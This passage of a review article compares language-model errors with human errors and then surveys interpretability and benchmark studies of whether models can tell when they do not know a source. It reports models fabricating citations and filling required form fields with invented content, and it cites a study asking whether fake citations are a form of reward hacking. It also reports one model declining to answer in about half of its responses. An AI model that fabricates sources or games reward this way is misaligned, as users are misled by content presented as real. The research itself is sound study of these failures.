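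LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that sort items into groups, to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. Their scores work like the confidence scores above, where 0.5 means guessing. The classifiers scored only 0.57 to 0.63 at telling human errors from those of Qwen3.5-27B and of GPT-OSS-120B at its highest effort setting, both of which solve more of these puzzles than people do. They scored 0.68 to 0.77 when the model was GPT-OSS-120B at its two lower settings, where it solves fewer than people do. Model errors more often involved stray arithmetic, while human errors more often left out a colouring step.

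These scores probably make the errors look more alike than they are. The method finds only rules a few edits away from the correct one, so it probably missed the strangest wrong answers, which would be the best evidence for Schneier and Sanders. The classifiers also used only crude counts of the operations each program had gained or lost.

The wrong answers looked similar, but people and models mostly failed on different puzzles. Over 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. A person who finds a puzzle easy therefore has only a weak reason to expect a model to solve it. If the model fails, its answer may well be one that another person would have given.

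*The Shared Word* (2026) found similar half-right answers in Dutch word puzzles, where one word has to fit several clues. The wrong answers from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and from the best human solver usually fitted one or two of the clues but not the rest. The comparison includes only one person, but it suggests that the ARC result does not depend on coloured grids.

### Similar effects with different errors

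A model can show an effect that psychologists often look for in people, such as doing worse when distracted, and still make quite different errors. In one task that Hou and colleagues used, the respondent sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models reported more false matches for lures, which are letters that match at the wrong distance, than for other letters. But the models also reported a match for 33% of letters that matched nothing nearby, compared with 7% for people.

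The Stroop task shows a similar gap. Respondents have to name a colour while ignoring a word that names a different one. This conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. Because both made more errors, a researcher who didn't report the size of the drops would have called the models human-like.

The text versions of these tasks differ somewhat from the tasks people did. A model reads a label giving the colour instead of seeing coloured ink, and the earlier letters stay in its prompt, so it doesn't need to remember them. This makes the excess of false matches stranger than it would be in a person, who might have forgotten the letters. Some models may have misunderstood the instructions, which would make this another test that requires more than the ability it is meant to measure.

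### Whether stronger models err more like people

Studies seem to disagree about what happens as models improve. Research on early models found that human-like errors appeared and then disappeared. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people say at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports that, on such problems, the oldest in a series of OpenAI models could not give sensible answers, the next ones made the human mistake, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 got the answers right. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* found much the same progression on 150 problems.

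Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, found the opposite trend at about the same time. In *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), he tested the models on problems drawn from a theory of how people reason. The rate of human-like fallacies rose from 18% in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4.

The theory holds that people treat information as a set of possible answers to a question and drop alternatives too soon when something new seems to favour one of them. Suppose you are told that either Mary holds an ace and another player a king, or John holds a queen and another player a jack, and then that Sally has a king. About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because John might have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally also holds a king.

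In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues used this theory to generate 383 new problems on which it predicts that people will commit a fallacy. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. On average, the models gave a logically correct answer 41% of the time. Models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, were not correct more often, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the ones the theory predicts for people (rank correlation 0.36).

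The order of an argument's premises doesn't affect its validity, but people often avoid a fallacy when the order is reversed. Many of the models did too. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became correct answers. Some answers might have changed even if the same question had been repeated, because models sample their output.

Nobody has tested these 383 problems on people. The comparison relies instead on the theory's predictions of how people would answer, so the result depends on how accurate those predictions are. The correlation is also modest, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

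By contrast, Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were less like people than some weaker models. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of their everyday problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people. Hou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its similarity to people.

Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Suppose people typically get 30 out of 100 questions wrong. Model X also gets 30 wrong, including 20 that people get wrong. Model Y gets only 5 wrong, all of which people also get wrong.

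| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Of these, also wrong for people | 20 | 5 |
| Questions on which model and people agree | 80 | 75 |
| Share of the model's errors that people share | 67% | 100% |

Y is less like people over the whole test because it avoids 25 of their mistakes, but every mistake it does make is one that people make too. Studdiford and Lupyan measured something like overall agreement, while Richardson and colleagues looked at the make-up of the errors, as LeGris and colleagues did with their classifiers. A stronger model can agree less with people overall while its errors become more like theirs.

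The choice of task also matters. The bat-and-ball problem has a well-known trap, and a model that has learned to work through the arithmetic will avoid it. Richardson and colleagues generated fresh problems on which higher-ranked models had no advantage, so those models still made plenty of errors to compare with people's. The fall in human-like errors in the early studies may therefore be specific to problems that models had learned to solve. Researchers could check this by testing whether people also fail the few everyday problems that GPT-5.2 still gets wrong.

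### Time and effort

A person can find a problem hard and still solve it, so errors are not the only sign of difficulty. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study in the journal PNAS in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave seven types of problem to people and to reasoning models. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both.

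*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averages 0.57 among problems of one type and is 0.97 between types. The higher figure is based on only seven averages. It is also compatible with the weak agreement about individual ARC puzzles, because the puzzles as a group can be demanding for both people and models even if different ones are hardest for each.

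The study drew three critical letters. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting barely affected its accuracy on most tasks. They suspected that the length of a trace reflects a learned habit of wordiness. Another letter raised the concern that a trace may not represent the computation that produces the answer. Claude's false account of carrying the one makes this concern plausible. In the third, Dujmović compared the match to one between a bird and a car, whose behaviour could correlate even though they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was about how people and models divide their effort among problems, not about the steps they take.

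Hu and Wang's results make wordiness alone an unlikely explanation. They compared easier sums with harder ones, such as sums without and with carrying, and in 47 of 48 comparisons the models used more tokens on the harder kind. Carrying slows people down noticeably when a sum is in numerals but not reliably when it is in words, and the larger of their two models showed the same difference.

The match does not extend to every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found the match in problems that ask for the best explanation of something, even after accounting for the extra time needed to read longer questions. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general relation between how long people took and how many tokens models used.

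### From errors to process

Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a shared process than shared right answers. Any sound method of addition gives 95 for 36 + 59, but there are many ways to get it wrong. A teacher who finds the same unusual mistake in two exam papers will suspect a connection.

Models may make the same mistakes as people because they learned from text that people wrote, including their bad arguments. A model could reproduce a mistake this way without sharing whatever led people to make it. Richardson and colleagues mention this possibility but draw no conclusion about mechanisms. Koralus suggests that a model might also learn to commit fallacies from examples of people reasoning well, because on his theory people's good and bad reasoning follow the same patterns.

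Errors can also match because a problem leads any solver with limited resources toward the same mistake. LeGris and colleagues think that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough, and they found that lowering GPT-OSS-120B's effort made the rules behind its errors simpler. Their method recovers the rule a solver may have applied to a grid but not how the solver chose it, and two solvers could reach the same bad rule in very different ways.

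Studdiford and Lupyan also examined attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the researchers changed a problem's content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. Others responded more to changes in its structure, such as replacing north with south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b quickly made its answers less like people's, while switching off the structural ones did less damage than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they examined most closely.

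The researchers conclude that these models make mistakes like people's because the models match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning probably relies heavily on pattern-matching too. The intervention is good evidence for the claim about models. The claim about people is inferred from behaviour, since the researchers did not perform a similar intervention on the participants. They also note that people can step back and notice their own errors. The researchers could not examine the inner workings of the most accurate models, so those may work differently.

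Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who treats sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning, because people show the same sensitivity. A critic who wants to keep the argument must either accept that people often don't reason about soup and stoves, or say that people are more competent than their performance shows, which might be equally true of models.

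Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome and one of Loru's co-authors, argues by contrast that models can match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), he describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people referred to outside facts, past events and their own experience, whereas the models' justifications reflected patterns of language.

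The justifications alone can't support such a strong conclusion, because neither models nor people always report accurately how they reached an answer. The errors that Loru and colleagues found are better evidence. A rater who relies on a homepage's tone and vocabulary will misjudge a careful outlet that sounds partisan, and the models tended to underrate reliable right-leaning outlets. This fits Quattrociocchi's account of what the models were using. But a hurried human reader might judge an unfamiliar site the same way, so the errors don't show that only a machine would make this mistake.

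Differences in error, too, are limited evidence that people and models are different kinds of thing. GPT-OSS-120B's errors were easier to tell from human errors at low effort than at high effort, but the model has the same parameters at every effort setting, and changing the setting doesn't make it a different kind of thing. Differences in error can come from how long a system works on a problem, what it has learned, or how the problem is presented. For example, people see ARC puzzles as pictures, while language models receive them as text.

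None of these tasks involves writing a citation. Most of them give the solver everything needed except common knowledge, so a wrong answer is usually a bad inference, whereas a model fabricates a citation when it fails to recall a reference and doesn't leave a blank. The general-knowledge questions with confidence ratings come closest, but people answering them choose between two given answers, while a model that invents a reference has to supply every detail itself. In a fair comparison, scholars would write out references in their own field from memory, with permission to leave gaps. Many of their entries would probably resemble GPT-4.1's garbled references to real papers. How many scholars would also supply a volume, an issue and page numbers for an article that doesn't exist is much harder to guess.

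## Whether a model can tell that it does not know a source

The citation rule can guide a model only if something inside the model differs between the papers it can cite and the papers it can't. Some people who call the comparison a category error deny that there is such a difference, arguing that a model computes every reference in the same way. Researchers can test whether there is one by examining a model while it runs.

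To produce each new token, a model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether a name is famous. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by adding together a few patterns, called directions, from a large stock. These directions are much like the features that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude. Steering means strengthening or weakening a direction while the model runs, much as those researchers swapped Texas for California. Probes and autoencoders can show that the activations contain some information, but only an intervention such as steering can show that the model uses it. For the probe scores below, 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect.

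### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for directions that were active at the end of one kind of name but not the other. One direction was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

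Steering with these directions changed whether the model abstained. Without steering, the chat version of the smallest model abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name direction, it abstained on almost all of them and also declined to answer a question about a well-known player. When they removed that direction from the model's parameters, it abstained much less often. Strengthening the known-name direction had a weaker effect overall, but made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

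The directions also affected how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads normally move facts about a name to where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name direction made them attend less to known names too.

The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained-only version of Gemma, yet the directions also controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

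### How familiarity switches off abstention

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a signal like this could lead a model to decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know. When they gave Claude the start of a sentence to complete, outside the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

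The trace of the chat answer contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant switch this group on, so Claude declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "basketball".

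When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

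The mechanism can fail when someone asks for a reference. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one.

Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude abstained about Karpathy as well. When they activated them for Batson, it invented an answer. This suggests the following sequence:

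1. Claude recognises Karpathy's name, and the known-name features become active.
2. They suppress the "can't answer" features, even though Claude cannot recall a paper he wrote.
3. Claude starts an answer, and the sentence now needs a title.
4. The most likely title is that of a famous paper in his field.

The ImageNet paper exists, so Claude's mistake was a false attribution. If no famous paper had fitted, Claude would presumably have fabricated a citation by putting together a title from likely words.

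### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

If a familiar name makes a model answer rather than abstain, the model's reliability depends on how well familiarity matches knowledge. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and knowledge separately in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models had to identify, in one sentence each, 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones.

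A probe read the activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. In every model, it scored at least 0.99 at distinguishing famous athletes from invented ones. It did just as well at distinguishing famous athletes from obscure real ones, so it was not merely detecting made-up names.

The models' answers were much worse. Brzezinka asked about each athlete five times and used another language model to mark the answers. Under strict marking, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Under more lenient marking, the figures were 6 and 33. When the small models failed, they mostly identified the athlete correctly but invented achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. No probe or other measure of the activations reliably predicted which famous athletes a model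 would describe correctly.

The models also hardly used the familiarity signal. Two thirds of their 2,520 answers were about obscure or invented athletes, but the models declined to answer only twice and hedged once.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why errors about familiar names are hard to detect. They had two small open models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because its training text often links Obama with Chicago. If the sentence is about Brenda Johnston, an unfamiliar name, the model may answer "Portland" without any such link.

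The researchers separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as relying on an association with the name. Methods for detecting errors in Llama 3 scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not rely on such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that did. When trained to abstain, the model learned to do so in 82% of the cases without an association and 33% of the cases with one.

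Some of this result is inevitable, because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the name in the way correct answers do. But these errors also resembled correct answers in parts of the model that the sorting method did not use. So the model computes its false answer about Obama in nearly the same way as a true one, but computes its false answer about Brenda Johnston differently. Errors that relied on an association made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar name would still make errors like the one about Obama.

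Whether a model invents an answer also depends on what the question asks. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of fact about made-up subjects, where the only correct response was to abstain. For some kinds of fact, one simple mathematical rule converts a model's representation of a subject fairly accurately into its representation of the answer. The better such a rule fitted, the more often the models invented answers (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84), possibly because the rule produces a plausible answer even for a subject the model has never encountered. A model might therefore abstain on one question about an unfamiliar researcher but invent an answer to another question about the same researcher.

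### Signals within a reference

A model may also contain information about which parts of a reference are wrong. Chen and colleagues ran finished references back through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, and trained separate probes to detect errors in the title, authors, year, venue and DOI, a publication's permanent identifier. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the detail it was trained for, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A probe trained to detect errors in the author list, for example, was almost no help in detecting a wrong title, so these results give no sign of one general signal that a reference is false.

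The researchers then looked for individual neurons, the units that produce the activations, that were more active when a detail was wrong. They found 224 for titles. Quadrupling these neurons' activity reduced the share of correct titles from 76% to 5%, but the study did not compare this with quadrupling the activity of random neurons, and any disturbance that large might do damage. Silencing the 224 neurons provides better evidence, because it raised the share of correct titles to 83%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 60%. For venues, silencing the neurons the researchers had identified did no better than silencing random ones.

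Probes can also run while a model is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations token by token. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.87. In a trial, the researchers used their probes to make a system abstain when the risk of fabrication was high.

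These probes also detected fabrications in text written by other models, so they may be responding to something that makes a detail doubtful whichever model wrote it, such as its rarity, rather than to information about the model's own limits. The citation rule, however, depends on what a particular model has retained. Researchers could test whether the probes track this by taking papers that one model can cite and another can't, and checking whether each model's probe matches what that model can cite.

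### The gap between the signal and the answer

A signal can help a model obey the citation rule only if it affects what the model writes. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name or unknown-name direction shifted this answer only a little.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models choose between answering and abstaining. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score for every possible token, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers compared the best token for starting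 an answer with the best token for starting an abstention such as "I don't know":

margin = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

The model leans towards answering if the margin is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one.

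The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average score of 0.81. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find out which parts of a model affect the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and to each of the blocks that process information between them. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question while applying pressure either to open all the gates or to close them. A part counted as important if its gate resisted this pressure, as about 5% did in a typical model. The parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which were often too weak to outweigh them.

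Amplifying the abstaining parts up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they leaned towards abstaining from 32% to about 42%. The improvement therefore came partly from withholding more good answers. A small extra network that read the activity of the relevant parts cut needless abstention to 13% and chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers did not reflect.

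The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Its results apply most directly when a user asks for a paper to support a claim that nobody has published. They are less informative about cases where the paper exists but the model has failed to retain it.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for a similar gap in mathematics. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem could be solved and another to predict whether the model's response would treat it as solvable. One problem was to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added condition that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 answered 1,170, although the first probe classified the problem as unsolvable.

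Across seven models, the solvability probe scored 0.66 to 0.87 and the probe for the model's verdict scored 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes relied on related but distinct directions. When the prompt warned that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verdict probe's prediction changed in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, and only the solvability probe's prediction changed in 8% to 13%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that when a model fabricates a solution, the fault is mainly in what it expresses rather than in what it knows.

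"Knows" may be too strong. The researchers trained the solvability probe on whether each problem really was solvable, so it might succeed by detecting contradictory wording that doesn't affect the model's answer. The verdict probe also had an easier task because it read activations from throughout the response, including places where the model may already have written that the problem had no solution.

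Steering increased abstention on unsolvable problems in two Qwen models. The researchers had to steer only at points where the solvability probe passed a threshold, because otherwise the smaller model also abandoned as many as 60% to 80% of the solvable problems. In Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1, steering changed the activations as intended but had no detectable effect on how often the models abstained. Those two models evidently contain information about solvability that a probe can read, but there is no evidence that this information affects whether they abstain.

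### Are the representations real?

Some critics doubt that researchers have found representations at all. In *Reify This*, an essay for The Ideas Letter, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse the field of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing. They mainly compare the field to early research on IQ. Psychologists used factor analysis to summarise the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests as a single number, *g*. They then treated *g* as a real thing that caused the scores.

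Weatherby and colleagues point out that factor analysis will find factors in any table of numbers, even one that combines oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. They regard a sparse autoencoder as a modern version of factor analysis, and see a further problem in that researchers often have a language model label the factors it finds. In one example, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" got the label "numeric values and related words".

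It is indeed easy to find patterns by chance. Brzezinka tested for this by randomly shuffling the labels "famous" and "invented" and repeating the search for the best layer. In about one shuffle in twenty, a probe scored around 0.73 or higher. With the true labels, the score was at least 0.99, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The labels in the Gemma study are also more trustworthy than the label about Homer, because Ferrando and colleagues based "known" and "unknown" on whether the model got facts about each name right.

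Interventions are a better answer to the comparison with *g*. Researchers can change one direction in a model, ask the same question again and compare the answers, whereas psychologists had no way to increase *g* in a person and see whether the test scores rose. Weatherby and colleagues describe one such intervention, in which Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fixed and Claude then said it was the bridge. They count this as a first step towards controlling a model, but not as real interpretation.

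If strengthening a direction makes a model abstain and removing it makes the model abstain less, then the direction helps cause abstention. This matters for the citation rule, which needs an internal state with that effect, whether or not the state deserves to be called a concept.

Interventions do not establish that a direction represents a lack of knowledge, because a direction that responded to unusual strings of letters might have much the same effect. Brzezinka's probe also distinguished obscure real athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.82 to 0.91. The models presumably knew almost nothing about either group, so the probe was detecting something besides familiarity. A strong intervention can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. The steering in the Gemma study was about twice as large as the activations it altered, so the study is good evidence of what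 the direction can do but weaker evidence of how much it does in normal use.

### Familiarity and knowing that one does not know

Lindsey and colleagues see signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits in Claude that let it know the extent of its own knowledge. That is a reasonable description of what happens with a name like Michael Batkin. But the citation rule requires a model to tell whether it knows a source for a particular claim, and familiarity with a name is only partly enough to determine that.

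Recognising an author's name often goes with knowing the author's papers, since a model that has never encountered the name is unlikely to have learned the papers. But a model can recognise the name without knowing the papers, as with Karpathy. If it can instead reproduce a paper but barely recognises its authors, relying on familiarity would make it leave out a source it could have given.

Many requests for sources give only a topic, such as river dredging, and almost every topic appears in a large model's training data. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features. If a familiar topic does the same, the model's default of declining to answer would do little to prevent invented sources for these ordinary requests.

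A model's familiarity with a name is therefore not the same as an ability to tell when it does not know a source. Signals about the answer itself come closer to that ability. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in an earlier Gemma model that was active before the answer began and separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73. The probes that Chen and colleagues trained on references were more accurate, but they needed the finished text. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, so the best current ones may have better signals.

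The complaint that a model should have noticed it did not know a source has a factual basis when its activations contained a signal of this and it wrote the reference anyway. The complaint has much less basis when a familiar name produced the same activations as a true reference would have.

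## How often models obey the rule, and what breaks it

Models that answer from memory still invent a large share of their references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026, on 69 passages from published biomedical papers. Each passage had one reference removed, and the models were asked to supply it without searching the web. The researchers looked up every title the models gave in four bibliographic indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if no paper matched.

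By this count, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses contained a fabricated reference. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Even when a reference named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically had the correct first author and made up the others.

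These figures do not show how often models break the citation rule. The prompts asked for a complete reference, with title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, so the results mainly show what happens when someone demands a source. Also, 50 of the 69 passages were originally published with a fabricated reference, and for some of them there may have been no suitable paper to find.

Two models often declined anyway, saying they could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, while no other model reached 3%. This accounts for much of Opus 4.8's low rate. When it did give a reference, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, compared with about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. Nobody knows what Opus 4.8 would have written when it declined, so the study cannot show whether it was good at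 recognizing when it would fabricate a reference or was merely reluctant to answer.

### How the wording of a request changes the answer

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing the citation rule. Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and methods before querying any model, then asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions called for a well-known work, a third for a real but obscure one with fewer than 50 citations, and a third for a work that does not exist. He checked each candidate for the last group against four databases and rejected any that resembled a real title.

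Every model answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second added a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format. The third added an instruction to "say so plainly rather than guessing" if the model was not certain a source existed, which is very close to the citation rule. The fourth added a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources, to test whether length alone increases the number of false references.

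The table gives the share of answers that contained at least one fabricated citation. An answer with no citations counts as free of fabrication.

| Work the question called for | Question alone | Citations requested | Abstention permitted | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

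Asking for citations raised the rate most on questions about well-known works, where it nearly tripled. This is probably because the prompt required two references, so a model that could supply the famous one still had to produce another.

These figures combine three models that had only been pretrained with nine versions of the same models after successive stages of post-training. The request for citations raised the post-trained models' rate from 39.5% to 68.9% and lowered the pretrained models' rate from 15.8% to 2.5%. The pretrained models' rate was low partly because they failed to cite sources when asked, not because they were more careful. They rarely cited anything under any prompt. A fourth pretrained model, which Naboulsi added later, cited heavily when asked, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

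The prompt for a long answer raised the post-trained models' rate only to 47.1%, so length explains at most a small part of the increase. The number of citations explains more, because an answer with three references has more chances to include a false one than an answer with one. When Naboulsi held the number of citations fixed, the difference between how post-trained and pretrained models responded to the request shrank a lot but did not disappear.

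Permission to abstain, by contrast, cut the share of answers with a fabricated citation from about 34% to 11% over all the questions. It also cut the share that cited anything from 67.7% to 31.9%. If the models had dropped citations at random, fabrication should have fallen by about half, as citing did. It fell by two thirds, and much more steeply for nonexistent works than for well-known ones. The instruction therefore seems to have made the models somewhat more selective about what they cited, as well as less likely to cite.

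It is much less clear that the models admitted ignorance. Naboulsi does not count statements such as "I know of no source", and he describes these models' abstention rate as near zero. Many of the answers without a citation may still have made the same claim. He also does not report how many correct references to well-known works the models left out because of the instruction, so nobody can calculate their discrimination from his results.

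The absolute rates are rough. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and when Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of those it had called fabricated were real. It also missed about a fifth of the fabricated ones, and its verdicts became harsher partway through the study. The differences between prompts are more trustworthy, since they are large and he found little sign that the judging model treated the prompts differently. All the models tested were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

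### When the prompt shows what is missing

Instructions to abstain work better when the prompt makes it clear that information is missing. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions and text to answer them from. The text was enough to answer ten of the questions. For the other 40, the text lacked the answer, the text gave two conflicting answers, or the user demanded a confident reply to a question the text couldn't settle.

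Without special instructions, GPT-4o answered 15 of the 40 questions on which it should have abstained. When the prompt told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it answered none of the 40, but it also declined one of the ten answerable questions. Discrimination rose from about 0.63 to 0.90, although the second figure is imprecise because only ten questions were answerable.

Hintsanen also asked 100 questions with no supporting text. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5, the weakest model, abstained on only 62.

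A model can pass this test only by comparing a question with a short text it has been given. Obeying the citation rule from memory is harder because the model has to judge what its parameters contain, for which it has much less reliable signals. Good results on supplied text are therefore weak evidence about invented references, but they do show that a model can treat "abstain if the evidence is insufficient" as a conditional.

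### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Software often has a model fill in a form instead of writing prose, so that another program can read the result. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether the form itself leads models to invent things. Each of 13 models had to describe how people were reacting to social media posts. The models saw the posts and their counts of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, so any description was an invention.

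The question and the post stayed the same while the answer format changed. In one format, the model wrote a few sentences. In another, it filled in a form that let it mark the evidence as insufficient or leave a field empty. The strictest form required a verdict on the mood, a list of themes and a typical quotation, and had no way to report missing evidence. The table shows how often five of the models invented a reaction, with at least 40 trials per format.

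| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

All nine open models in the study, including Gemma, scored 100% on the strict form, the worst possible result. Most did almost as badly when the form offered a way out. Haiku scored zero on the strict form because it wrote an explanation every time instead of filling it in, and Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. These explanations were honest, but a program that requires a completed form would register them as crashes.

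Usman included controls to check that the models were responding to the missing evidence. In one version of the posts, three replies all took the same side, so the models could correctly describe the reaction. The language model that marked the prose answers did not flag any of these descriptions as invented. Other tests used customer support tickets and a form with fields for the customer's mood, main complaints and a quotation. When the ticket included a transcript of the call, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly in all 20 trials.

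When the ticket said that nobody had transcribed the call, GPT-5.5 still invented a mood in all 20 trials, usually "frustrated". But it never invented a quotation, and wrote "no quote available" instead. The quotation field accepted any text, while the mood field accepted only words from a fixed list, none of which let GPT-5.5 report that the information was missing.

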